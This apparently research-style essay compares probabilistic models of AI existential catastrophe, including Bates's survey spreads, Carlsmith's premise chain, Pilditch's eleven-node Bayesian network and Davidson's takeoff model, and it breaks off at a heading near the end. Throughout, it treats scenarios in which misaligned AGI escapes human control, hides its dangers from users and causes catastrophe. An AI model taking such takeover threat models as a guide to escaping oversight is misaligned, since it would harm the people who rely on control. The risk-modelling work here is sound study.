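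Another commenter pointed out that about 7.6% of Bates's products were above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products is 9.65%. At a third commenter's request, Bates also took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question and multiplied the six means, which gave 9.74%. He attributed the small difference to missing answers in the survey. So when both figures use the arithmetic mean, adding the spread has almost no effect on the probability. The contrast he draws between 18.7% and 1.6% arises because he took the geometric mean of the odds for each question to get the first figure and over the finished products to get the second.

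*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why the same technique gave a real result for the Fermi paradox. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether our galaxy contains billions of other civilisations or none. The average number would be enormous, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. The Fermi paradox depends on how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and more spread puts more of it there. If a coin toss had instead decided whether the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% or zero, the probability of catastrophe would be 5%, the average of the two.

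Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that no single average could replace the full distribution. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder tells you that the chance is 50% if an electrician named Smith wired the house and about 1% otherwise. You would then want to find out who did the wiring, because you would sell the house if Smith did it but keep it if someone else did.

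This is a good argument for looking for a factor that makes the risk high or low, but the survey can't show that one exists. One commenter imagined two respondents. The first thinks a coin toss in 2040 will decide our survival. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Both put the risk at 50%, and Bates's method treats them identically. The spread in his results measures disagreement between respondents. To say that we probably live in a low-risk world, he would need a variable like the electrician, such as alignment difficulty, and estimates of the risk in each of its states.

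### Reversing the framing

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires every step to happen. A model can instead make survival require every step, for example if people must solve six open problems in time to avoid catastrophe. Widening the spreads then raises the median risk, because it lowers the median chance of survival. With the invented 90% and 30% values applied to the six problems, the mean risk is 95.3% with or without the spread, but the median risk rises from 95.3% to 98.0%. A reader who took medians for probabilities would conclude that greater uncertainty lowers the risk in Carlsmith's framing and raises it in the reversed one.

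Rewording the premises as negatives doesn't reverse the effect. Saying that there is a 35% chance that misaligned systems do no great damage is the same as saying that there is a 65% chance that they do, so the product is unchanged. The effect reverses only when a modeller changes which outcome, catastrophe or survival, requires every condition to be met, and that is a disagreement about the world. Soares, whose estimate of 77% appears earlier, thinks survival needs many things to go right, because many groups are building AGI and any one of them could cause the disaster. Martin and colleagues point out that a fixed list of conditions for survival leaves out muddling through, which is how humanity has handled earlier threats. They think modellers should be uncertain about the framing itself. Participants in a workshop on their model thought that Carlsmith's chain leans towards optimism, but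 they didn't think that adopting the pessimistic framing instead would fix this.

### The covariance that both models leave out

The mean stays flat because the inputs are independent. For two inputs x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and cov is the covariance. For a chain of six, the mean of the product equals the product of the means only if each new input is uncorrelated with the product of the inputs before it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives this identity and concedes that the covariances are "likely not really zero for numerous reasons", but the model contains none.

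To estimate the chance that deployed systems do great damage, workshop participants had to average over worlds where aligned systems already provide a defence, worlds where early accidents have provoked a strong response, and worlds where a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to react. The same circumstances affect the next premise, whether humanity loses control permanently, so they may be a source of dependence between the two. The three modellers suggest replacing the yes-or-no alignment premise with a distribution over alignment difficulty and a chance of success at each level, but they didn't build this version.

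To add a shared cause to the invented example, suppose alignment is hard or easy with equal probability. If it is hard, each premise has a 75% chance of taking its 90% value, and if it is easy, a 25% chance. Each premise still averages 60%, but any two inputs now have a correlation of 0.25.

| Six inputs averaging 60% | Mean of the product | Median | Chance that the product is below 1% | Chance that it is above 50% |
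|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent spreads | 4.7% | 2.0% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Spreads with a shared driver | 9.3% | 2.0% | 43% | 8.9% |

The driver doubles the mean probability of catastrophe and leaves the median unchanged. Very low and very high products both become more common because the premises now tend to be low together or high together. Almost all of the increase in the mean comes from the high products. If the driver fully determined all six inputs, so that they were all 90% or all 30%, the mean would be 27%.

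Bates's survey gives some evidence that real inputs behave like this. His sampling combines answers from different people, which removes any tendency for the same person to be pessimistic about several questions. At a commenter's suggestion, he also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together.

| How Bates combined the answers | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn from different people | 1.6% | 9.65% |
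| Each person's own answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the probability of catastrophe by about four-fifths, though missing answers make the comparison rough. Bates judged that correlation might be lowering his result by about 50%, but he didn't think this invalidated the result because the estimates span orders of magnitude. He also checked the correlations between pairs of questions and found that they mostly involved the alignment question. But weak pairwise correlations can compound over six premises, and a 50% error is large compared with the differences his choice of method was meant to settle.

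The commenter who suggested the comparison added that the correlation might reflect reasoning errors. Some respondents may give high numbers to everything out of habit, in which case mixing people's answers would remove a bias. But if the pessimists share a view about how hard alignment is, mixing their answers with other people's discards part of their argument. The survey didn't ask about drivers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

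Another commenter gave an extreme example. Aida gives each of the six stages a 10% probability and Bjorn gives each 99%, so Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%. If we trust them equally, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. Averaging their answers stage by stage and multiplying gives only 2.6%, which is wrong because it trusts them equally at every stage. If the first stage happens, that is evidence for Bjorn, so our trust in him should rise from 50% to 91% and his answers should count for more at later stages. Whether Aida or Bjorn is right therefore acts as a shared parent of all six stages.

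This problem arises even if every respondent conditions perfectly, because it comes from pooling the answers of people who disagree. It doesn't arise for a single forecaster whose figures are fully conditional, so the flat mean in the Analytica experiment is correct if Carlsmith's figures meet that condition. A modeller should add the covariance only when the inputs are a group's answers averaged separately for each question, or when a single forecaster hasn't updated enough on the earlier premises.

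### Uncertainty about the structure

Commenters on Bates's essay also objected that he accounted for uncertainty in the inputs but treated the model as certain. One argued that a chain of six steps tends to produce low figures, because some respondents drift towards 50% or don't condition enough on the earlier steps, and low answers dominate a product. The same survey built on a model with many routes to catastrophe would probably give a much higher figure, which the commenter thought would be just as biased. The commenter proposed asking people how much they believe each model, running the analysis on each one, and averaging the results.

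Averaging across models can change the estimate substantially. In an invented example, a modeller gives 90% weight to a chain that yields 5% and 10% weight to a many-routes model that yields 80%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%, and more than half of it comes from the model the modeller thinks unlikely.

Bates agreed that the model's structure deserved investigation but said this would take another essay, and he later wrote one that adds the timing of events. He didn't accept that changing the structure would necessarily raise the estimate, because the contest asked only about AI that escapes human control, and a model with more routes might show that people misuse AI deliberately before that can happen. He accepted that two of his statements were too broad and agreed to limit them to loss-of-control catastrophe. When a commenter thought several of Carlsmith's steps were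 unnecessary, Bates replied that a model should multiply probabilities where several things must all happen and add them where there are alternatives. He said that people who believe in many routes should publish a model that includes them, since his search had found only Carlsmith's.

Changes in structure can move an estimate in either direction, as Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the four layers of safety described by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Grossi starts from their 6.25% risk, which comes from giving each layer a 50% chance of failing. But some methods of overseeing AI rely on aligned AI, which is unavailable once alignment has failed. Grossi assumes that half of oversight's chance of success comes from such methods, so its chance of failing rises from 50% to 75% and the risk to 9.4%. When he adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on banning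 the research, and treats the three kinds as equally likely, the risk rises to 10.4%.

He then considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one layer for these, again with a 50% chance of failing, cuts the risk from the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.39%. Grossi admits that splitting probabilities evenly between options is a controversial principle, and he concludes that no sensible figure or range exists for the unknown stories.

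## Pilditch's eleven-node Bayesian network

Toby Pilditch, who studies how people reason under uncertainty, entered the same Future Fund contest as Bates. Bates put spreads on a chain of premises, whereas Pilditch replaced the chain with a network. He published every probability in it, so a reader can check his result by hand. The network appeared in November 2022 in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* and gives a 1.68% chance that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

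### The nodes and their tables

Pilditch borrowed part of the layout from legal reasoning, in which a court considers whether a murder suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. His equivalents are an AGI's power to cause a catastrophe, its misaligned goals and its ability to escape human control. He also included the conditions that somebody builds the AGI and that people have an incentive to build and deploy it.

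Five nodes have no parents, so each has a single probability for a given year.

| Parentless node | Meaning | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Build feasibility | The computing power for AGI is sufficient and affordable | 65% |
| Viable design | A design exists that can plan and is strategically aware | 65% |
| Opacity | Users can't recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% |
| System blindness | Users don't understand the setting in which they place the AGI well enough to spot misuse or loss of control | 40% |
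| System susceptibility | That setting gives an AGI enough levers to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

He based the two 65% figures on existing analyses, including Carlsmith's, and chose the other three himself after weighing arguments in both directions.

The remaining six nodes have parents, and most of their table entries are zero. Without a viable design, for instance, an AGI can't have misaligned goals.

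| Node | Parents | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Design, blindness | 80% if users are blind, 60% if not; 0% without a design |
| Escape from control | Design, blindness | The same |
| Sufficient power | Design, susceptibility | 100% if both are true, otherwise 0% |
| Incentive | Opacity, misaligned goals, escape, power | 80% if the dangers are opaque; 1% to 80% if they are visible |
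| AGI built | Incentive, feasibility, design | 95% with an incentive, 50% without; 0% unless it is feasible and a design exists |
| Catastrophe | Misaligned goals, escape, power, AGI built, incentive | 95% with an incentive, 10% without; 0% unless the other four are all true |

Most of the judgement in the network is in the incentive table, which gives the chance that users want an AGI. If they can see that it has misaligned goals and can escape control, the chance is 1%. If they can see that it has misaligned goals but they can control it, the chance is 60% or 70%, depending on whether it has the power to cause a catastrophe. If they can see that it has good goals but they can't control it, the chance is 30% or 70%, depending on its power. The chance is 80% if they can see that it has good goals, is controllable and lacks the power to cause a catastrophe. It is also 80% if nobody can see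 the AGI's dangers.

The model needs 73 probabilities, five for the parentless nodes and 68 for the table entries. A full joint distribution over eleven true-or-false variables would need 2,047. The model needs fewer because some nodes have no arrow between them, and each missing arrow is an assumption. For example, there is no arrow between feasibility and design, so Pilditch assumes that learning about one gives no information about the other.

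### The reported results

Pilditch represents uncertainty about his inputs with standard deviations. Each parentless node has a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points in 2070. The standard deviation is 10 points for most of the uncertain table entries, 5 for the near-certain ones, and zero for those that follow from logic. For each year, his program draws a value for every input, evaluates the network and repeats this 10,000 times. The figures after the ± signs are one standard deviation of the results.

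| | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has built AGI | 5.61% ± 2.65 | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Misaligned AGI has caused a catastrophe | Not reported | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| The same, given that somebody has built AGI | Not reported | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

Pilditch noted that another uncertainty analysis had produced an estimate very similar to his 1.68%, apparently meaning Bates's 1.6%. The match is a coincidence. Bates assumed that AGI exists, so the comparable figures are Bates's ordinary mean of 9.65% and Pilditch's 5.32%.

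### Evaluating the network by hand

Calculating the 2070 figure from the central values alone takes five steps. Catastrophe requires a viable design, a feasible build, a susceptible system, misaligned goals and escape from control, so the calculation only needs to cover the cases where all five hold.

1. **Design and susceptibility.** These have no common parent, so their probabilities multiply: 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13. In these worlds an AGI has sufficient power with certainty.
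2. **Misaligned goals and escape.** Both depend on blindness, so the calculation has to treat its two states separately. Users are blind with probability 0.4, and then both dangers are present with probability 0.8 × 0.8. Users are not blind with probability 0.6, and then the figure is 0.6 × 0.6. The total is 0.256 + 0.216 = 0.472, and multiplying by 0.13 gives 0.0614.
3. **Feasibility.** Multiplying by 0.65 gives 0.0399.
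4. **Incentive.** With all three dangers present, the incentive exists with probability 0.80 if they are opaque and 0.01 if they are visible. Each case is equally likely, so the average is 0.405.
5. **Building and catastrophe.** Both depend on the incentive, so its two states need separate treatment as well. With an incentive, the probability of both is 0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.3655. Without one, it is 0.595 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.0298. The total is 0.3953.

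The answer is 0.0399 × 0.3953 = 0.0158, or about 1.58%.

A shared parent matters in steps 2 and 5. A modeller who averaged over blindness first would multiply 0.68 by 0.68 in step 2 and get 0.462 instead of 0.472, a small error. Averaging over the incentive first in step 5 would give 0.68 for building and 0.44 for catastrophe, which multiply to 0.30, about a quarter below the correct 0.395. This error is larger because the incentive affects its two children much more than blindness affects its own.

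Only 16 of the 73 probabilities enter this calculation. Fourteen of the 16 incentive entries aren't used, because they describe an AGI that lacks at least one of the three dangers and so can't cause the catastrophe. They still affect how likely people are to build AGI, and with them included, the central values give a 32.2% chance that somebody has built it by 2070, close to the reported 31.55%.

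The hand result is a tenth of a percentage point below the reported 1.68%. The gap is more likely to come from the limits of 0% and 100% on probabilities than from random error, which over 10,000 runs would be about 0.01 points. A bell curve centred on 1% with a standard deviation of 5 points puts 42% of its draws below zero, and the average rises however the program handles them. If the spreads are bell curves and the program moves out-of-range draws to the nearest limit, the average risk is about 1.60%. If it redraws them, the average is about 1.70%. Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't explain the gap by itself. Each route to catastrophe uses any given table entry at most once, so if the draws are independent, the average result equals the result at the average inputs, as in the Analytica model.

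Catastrophe requires somebody to have built AGI, so the probability of catastrophe given AGI is the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of AGI. Dividing the reported 1.68% by 31.55% gives the reported 5.32%, and the central values give 4.9%. The two 65% figures, for feasibility and design, don't affect this ratio because they multiply both the numerator and the denominator. That made the conditional question attractive a few months later, when Pilditch wrote his amended 2023 version for Open Philanthropy's contest. He said that the release of GPT models had probably raised several inputs, notably build feasibility. He dropped the questions about when AGI would arrive and kept the 5.32%.

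The network can also infer causes from effects. Given only that a viable AGI design exists, the probability that the AGI would have misaligned goals is 68%. Given that somebody has built it, the probability falls to 65%, because developers who could see the danger would have been less likely to go ahead.

### Where the dependence comes from

Misaligned goals and escape from control each have a marginal probability of 0.65 × 0.68 = 0.442. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.472 = 0.307, compared with 0.195 if they were independent. Their phi coefficient is about 0.45, which looks like a strong link between an AGI's motives and its ability to escape control.

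Nearly all of the correlation between the two premises comes from the requirement that a design exist. Both premises are false in the 35% of worlds without a viable design, which is enough to make them tend to be true or false together. Among worlds with a viable design, phi is only about 0.04. Of the total covariance of 0.111, the design requirement contributes 0.105 and blindness contributes 0.006. Blindness contributes little because it raises the probability of each premise by only 20 points, from 60% to 80%, and the covariance formula multiplies two such shifts.

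A premise chain already accounts for the design condition. If a forecaster put "a viable design exists" first, estimated misaligned goals and escape at 68% each given a design, ignored blindness, and kept the rest of the calculation the same, the answer would be 1.54% instead of 1.58%. The network's most influential shared parent therefore corrects an error that forecasters would make only if they multiplied marginal probabilities.

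Multiplying five probabilities shows how large that error is. Four are the marginal probabilities of the necessary conditions: 44.2% for misaligned goals, 44.2% for escape, 13% for power and 32.2% for AGI being built. The fifth is the 65.9% chance of catastrophe when all four conditions hold and the incentive has its marginal probability. Restoring the dependence one piece at a time leads back to the network's answer.

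| Calculation | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| All marginals multiplied | 0.54% |
| Viable design counted once instead of four times | 1.96% |
| Blindness shared by misaligned goals and escape | 2.00% |
| Incentive responds to the dangers and affects both building and catastrophe | 1.58% |

The last row is lower because visible dangers discourage people from building or deploying the AGI. The marginal probability of an incentive is 66%, but 40.5% when all three dangers are present.

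These results don't fit Pilditch's general case for networks. He argues that multiplying a chain of probabilities assumes a single line of causes, and that ignoring shared parents leads to overconfidence. He illustrates this with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who dismissed a second report of some news because it might have come from the same source as the first. Lincoln's point holds for evidence, because two reports from one source support a claim less than two independent reports would. But for premises that must all be true, leaving out a cause that pushes them in the same direction makes the estimate too low, as the first two rows of the table show. Pilditch does recognise that a shared parent can push premises in opposite directions, so that its effects on the conclusion cancel.

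His worked example of a hidden parent has a related problem. He starts with a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if so, which gives 24%. He then adds an incentive with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, the chance that somebody builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without, and the total falls to 17%. He says that leaving out the incentive made the 24% a systematic overestimate. But the new figures imply that the chance of building a feasible AGI is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%, not 80%. A forecaster who had believed them from the start would have used 56% and reached 17% without a network. Adding the parent shows that two judgements are inconsistent, which is useful, but it can't show which is wrong.

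People do seem to judge dependence poorly. In its review of the psychology of reasoning, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) cites experiments by Pilditch in which people sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how much dependence between pieces of evidence matters. This supports using a network to do the arithmetic, though people still have to supply the probabilities in its tables.

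### What drives the answer

Setting each parentless node to certainly false and then certainly true, with everything else at its central value, shows how much it matters.

| Node | Risk by 2070 if false | Risk by 2070 if true |
|---|---|---|
| System susceptibility | 0% | 7.9% |
| Opacity | 0.23% | 2.9% |
| Viable design | 0% | 2.4% |
| Build feasibility | 0% | 2.4% |
| System blindness | 1.2% | 2.1% |

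Opacity has a large effect although it has an arrow to only one node. The risk is 12.5 times as high if users certainly can't see the dangers as it is if they certainly can. The difference comes from the 1% entry, under which people who recognise an uncontrollable, misaligned AGI almost never want it. When users can see the dangers, about 85% of the remaining risk comes from people building the AGI without an incentive and deploying it by mistake, through deception or through a bad actor. This figure depends on the 50% entry, which Pilditch calls a strong candidate for further research, and the 10% entry, which he varies from 0% to 40%.

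The risk is proportional to susceptibility, which has a central value of 20% and a standard deviation of 14.16 points. Lowering or raising susceptibility by one standard deviation gives a risk of about 0.5% or 2.7%. Design and feasibility each have a spread of only about a fifth of their central value, so susceptibility contributes most of the reported ±1.25 points. It is also one of the least analyzed inputs. Pilditch describes it as an amalgam of several factors and highly recommends further research on it.

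Carlsmith's 65% already covers both possibility and affordability. Pilditch uses 65% for an affordable build and another 65% for a viable design, and treats the two as independent. The probability of both is therefore 42%, for something close to what Carlsmith put at 65%. If the two nodes were always true or false together, the network would give 2.4% instead of 1.6%.

This explains part of the gap between Pilditch's result and Carlsmith's 5%. The two models divide the argument differently, but their inputs fall into three rough groups.

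| Part of the argument | Carlsmith | Pilditch |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 42% |
| It is misaligned, people lose control of it, and it can cause a catastrophe | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| People want it, and the remaining steps follow | 76% | 39.5% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.6% |

The middle row is almost the same in both models, and it contains the shared parent that Pilditch added to connect misaligned goals with escape. The difference between 5% and 1.6% comes from the second 65% and from the assumption that people who see the dangers will refuse the AGI. Carlsmith could have included that assumption in his chain by lowering the probability of a premise.

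### Adding a node for alignment difficulty

The network has no node for alignment difficulty or takeoff speed. The difficulty of building aligned systems is reflected only in the 60% and 80% entries for misaligned goals, which depend on blindness, a driver that concerns how well users understand the setting. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that several participants in the workshop on the Analytica model suggested splitting Carlsmith's third premise to give the difficulty of creating aligned systems its own component. Participants also wanted the model to show how detecting misalignment affects deployment, which Pilditch's network does with arrows from the three dangers and opacity to the incentive.

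Replacing the blindness node with one for alignment difficulty would raise the risk by 2070 from 1.58% to 1.71%, with values invented for this test. In the test, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Given a viable design, misaligned goals and escape each have a probability of 0.90 if alignment is hard and 0.46 if it is easy. The overall probability of each, given a design, is still 0.68, but the probability of both becomes 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.2116 = 0.511.

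This is a small change for a driver that shifts each premise's probability by 44 points and raises phi among worlds with a design from 0.04 to 0.22. Correlation adds little to the joint probability of premises that are already likely. Even if misaligned goals and escape always occurred together, their joint probability given a design would rise only to 0.68, and the risk to 2.3%.

Susceptibility, at 20%, leaves more room. Difficulty could plausibly affect it, because if alignment is easy, trustworthy AI systems can help defend the infrastructure that a misaligned one would attack. Suppose susceptibility is 0.35 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy, which keeps the average at 0.20. The joint probability of susceptibility, misaligned goals and escape, given a design, is now

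0.5 × 0.35 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2116 = 0.147,

compared with 0.2 × 0.511 = 0.102 when difficulty left susceptibility alone. The risk rises to 2.46%, more than half as much again as in the original network, although every marginal that the driver touches is the same as before.

Difficulty might also affect opacity, though even the direction of the effect is unclear. Systems that are hard to align may also be hard to understand, or they may fail early and obviously. The last two rows of the next table cover both directions, with opacity at 0.7 in one state and 0.3 in the other.

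| What difficulty affects | Risk if alignment is hard | Risk if alignment is easy | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals and escape | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Also susceptibility | 4.7% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Also opacity, higher if alignment is hard | 6.3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Also opacity, lower if alignment is hard | 3.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

An arrow to opacity can therefore add to or cancel the effect of the arrow to susceptibility. In every version, the figures for the hard and easy worlds differ by more than the overall figures differ between versions, so evidence about difficulty would change the estimate more than most choices about where to draw the arrows.

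Pilditch's own reasoning also points to a shared cause that he left out. He says that warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people to the danger, might reduce both susceptibility and users' blindness, yet the two nodes are independent in the network. Suppose, as another invented case, that warning shots have a 50% chance of occurring. If they occur, susceptibility is 0.1, blindness 0.3 and opacity 0.3. If they don't, the figures are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three averages match Pilditch's, but the risk rises from 1.58% to 1.92%.

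### Placeholders and time

Pilditch says he is an expert on modelling complex inference problems, not on AI. He colour-coded the table entries by how well founded they are. Green entries follow from logic. Yellow entries draw on existing analyses but are uncertain because he uses those analyses in a new way. Orange entries are new considerations that experts haven't yet analysed thoroughly, and he describes his figures for them as plausible placeholders. He calls the incentive figures for visible dangers speculative. He invited readers to change the numbers, arrows and nodes, and published the code so they could.

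The sampling doesn't make up for this, because the spreads are also judgements. Pilditch sets a spread for each input separately and describes no correlation between the draws. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, find that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that modellers rarely justify this. In Pilditch's network, errors in the inputs could easily have a common source. If he has underestimated the pace of AI progress, for instance, his values for design and feasibility are both too low, and his value for susceptibility may be too. In the extreme case, where the draws for those three inputs always moved together by the same number of points, the average risk would rise from 1.58% to about 2.1%.

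*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows how data might replace some of the placeholders. It proposes a network for AI-assisted phishing in which benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other evaluations would inform the node probabilities. Phishing happens every day, so researchers can count attacks. Few of Pilditch's nodes have comparable data. Tests could help show whether users can recognise a system's dangerous features, but nobody can run trials of whether civilisation is susceptible to a catastrophe.

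Pilditch's last main caveat is that the program evaluates each year separately, although his inputs change from year to year, most of them in a straight line. If somebody builds AGI in 2045 and the world survives, the 2070 calculation doesn't take that into account. He notes that this affects the 5.32%, which assumes that somebody has built AGI by 2070 but doesn't specify when. By then, an AGI built in 2040 would have had thirty years to cause a catastrophe, compared with one year for an AGI built in 2069.

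The same limitation affects the 2023 version's claim that the risk given AGI accelerates, taking nearly 50 years to reach 5% and about 30 more to reach 10%. Pilditch stresses that the model derives this curve rather than assuming it, but the curve follows from his straight-line inputs. Opacity, blindness and susceptibility all rise over time, and multiplying rising quantities gives a product that accelerates. Whether the real risk would accelerate depends partly on whether people learn from early failures, which the model can't represent because no year affects the next.

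He suggests a dynamic Bayesian network as the remedy, with a copy of every node for each year and arrows from one year's nodes to the next year's. Warnings in 2050 could then lower blindness in 2051 without creating a loop in the diagram. Feedback is central to his 2024 report, which describes organisations that rely on language models for decisions whose quality is hard to judge, so that errors go unnoticed, trust grows and use spreads further. A dynamic version could represent that cycle, which the eleven-node network can't, but it would require estimates of how strongly each year's nodes affect the next year's, on top of the 73 probabilities the network already needs.

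## Timelines and takeoff speed as upstream variables

Pilditch's program treats each year separately, so the date when AGI arrives doesn't affect how long people have to prepare. Alex Bates, whose survey supplied the independent spreads described earlier, built a second model around timing for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070. In Bates's model, an early AGI is more dangerous because it leaves less time to solve alignment, but there is no variable for takeoff speed. Two larger simulations calculate the arrival date and takeoff speed from the same inputs, so it is hard to justify treating the two as independent parents.

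### A race between catastrophe and alignment

Bates compares Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with one runner, who gets to destroy humanity on reaching the finish. Each premise is a hurdle, and the product of the premises is the chance that the runner finishes. Bates argues that we should care about the chance that the runner finishes first, because other events could end the race. His simulation has three runners:

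- **Out-of-control AI** passes through Carlsmith's steps, with a stretch of time between one step and the next.
- **Alignment** is a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI falls to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe** covers events such as a pandemic, an asteroid, permanent totalitarian rule or the deliberate use of AI for mass killing.

Bates took the inputs from his 2022 survey of people who follow AI risk. He fixed the probability of each step at the survey's mean, so that any change in the result would come from the structure of the model. In each of thousands of runs, the program randomly picks dates from those that respondents gave and records which comes first. To match the contest question, he assumed that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070.

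The median respondent put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe. When the dates vary, alignment sometimes comes first, and the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI falls from 9.8% in the version without dates to 6.7%. Some of the difference moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so Bates warns that the drop slightly overstates how much safer humanity is.

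Bates also fixed the arrival of AGI at each end of its range, 2024 and 2070. In his model, the risk is roughly half as high if AGI arrives in 2070 as if it arrives in 2024. In a Bayesian network, these two runs would be two rows of a conditional probability table with timelines as the parent. From the difference, Bates estimates that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though he doubts that his model is good enough for that judgement.

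The halving depends on alignment research staying on schedule even if AGI comes later. If researchers can only solve alignment by studying systems close to AGI, a later AGI would also mean a later solution, and delaying AGI would help less.

Bates lists other limits of his work. He treats alignment as a single event, although it may come in several steps, and he assumes that time limits progress, when money or expertise might instead. The model doesn't account for governments changing how much they spend on alignment research in response to the danger. The survey had no question specifically about catastrophe by 2070, and some of its questions were ambiguous. When a respondent gave no date for alignment, Bates assumed the person thought it impossible. He also tried a version in which a reliable test for misalignment counts as a solution if it comes before people hand power to AI systems.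 This moved much more probability from catastrophe to alignment, but he left it out of his main result because he didn't trust his understanding of the subject.

### What separate draws lose

Bates says he picks each date at random from the survey's answers. He used the same method for probabilities in an earlier essay, where a single simulated case could combine the answers of six people. He doesn't mention keeping each respondent's dates together, so the simulation appears to draw the catastrophe date and the alignment date separately.

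Drawing the dates of catastrophe and alignment separately ignores any tendency for the same person to put both early or both late. Someone who expects rapid progress might expect both dangerous systems and good tools for aligning them soon. As an invented example, suppose both dates follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 years, centred on 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. The chance that alignment comes first depends on the correlation between the two dates.

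| Correlation between the two dates | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 42% |
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 23% |

If the dates move together, alignment usually arrives a few years late. Independent dates are often far apart in either direction, so alignment comes first more often. A positive correlation would therefore raise the risk above Bates's figure, and a negative one would barely lower it.

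In the survey, about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more gave nearly the same date for both. As a rough check, if Bates had kept each respondent's two dates paired, alignment would have come first in about a fifth of the draws, and the risk would have fallen from 9.8% to about 7.8% before counting unrelated disasters. His estimate of 6.7% is lower, but his published figures don't show how much of the difference comes from drawing the dates separately and how much from those disasters.

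A respondent who expects AGI soon may also think each of Carlsmith's steps is more likely, perhaps because rushed developers make more mistakes. The fixed probabilities leave out this second kind of dependence, so in Bates's model the arrival date affects the risk only through the time left for alignment.

### Davidson's shared inputs

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy simulates how AI progress could speed up as AI does more of the work of improving AI. Its projected dates are now old, but it shows how one set of inputs can determine both timelines and takeoff speed. Davidson measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year of work to adapt the AI and the workplace. Most of this period comes before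 human-level AI, whereas takeoff usually means progress from human level to far beyond it.

The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations. He thinks training AI that can do 20% of tasks would take about one ten-thousandth as many, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he considers a gap of one to eight plausible. In the simplest version of his model, takeoff time is this gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

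The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years, and then lets AI automate research and other work, which shortens it to about five. Drawing all the inputs at random reduces the median to about three years, partly because the draws favour smaller gaps and partly because they allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

The arrival date depends on many of the same inputs.

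| Input | Change | Arrival of full automation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train AGI | Lower | Earlier | Faster |
| Growth of spending on AI | Faster | Earlier | Faster |
| Pace of software improvement | Faster | Earlier | Faster |
| Gap between AI that does 20% of tasks and AGI | Narrower, with the compute needed for AGI unchanged | Later | Faster |

Lower training requirements bring AGI closer, and they also speed up takeoff in two ways. If AGI needs only 100 times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap crossed during takeoff can't exceed a factor of 100. Companies would also start takeoff using only a small share of the world's AI chips for their largest run, so they could cross much of the gap by increasing that share. Davidson guesses that the share could triple every year until it reaches a cap.

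Faster growth in spending and software speeds up progress both before and during takeoff. He used a cautious estimate in which software quality doubles every 2.5 years. He says a more aggressive one would bring AGI two to five years closer and also speed up takeoff.

A narrow gap, by contrast, makes takeoff faster but timelines longer. AI that can do a large share of research then arrives only shortly before AGI, so developers get little help from it on the way. Davidson finds that narrowing the gap enough to make takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years. Short timelines go with fast takeoff if people are mainly uncertain about how hard AGI is to build, but with slow takeoff if they agree on that and are mainly uncertain about the gap.

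### How strong the link is in Davidson's model

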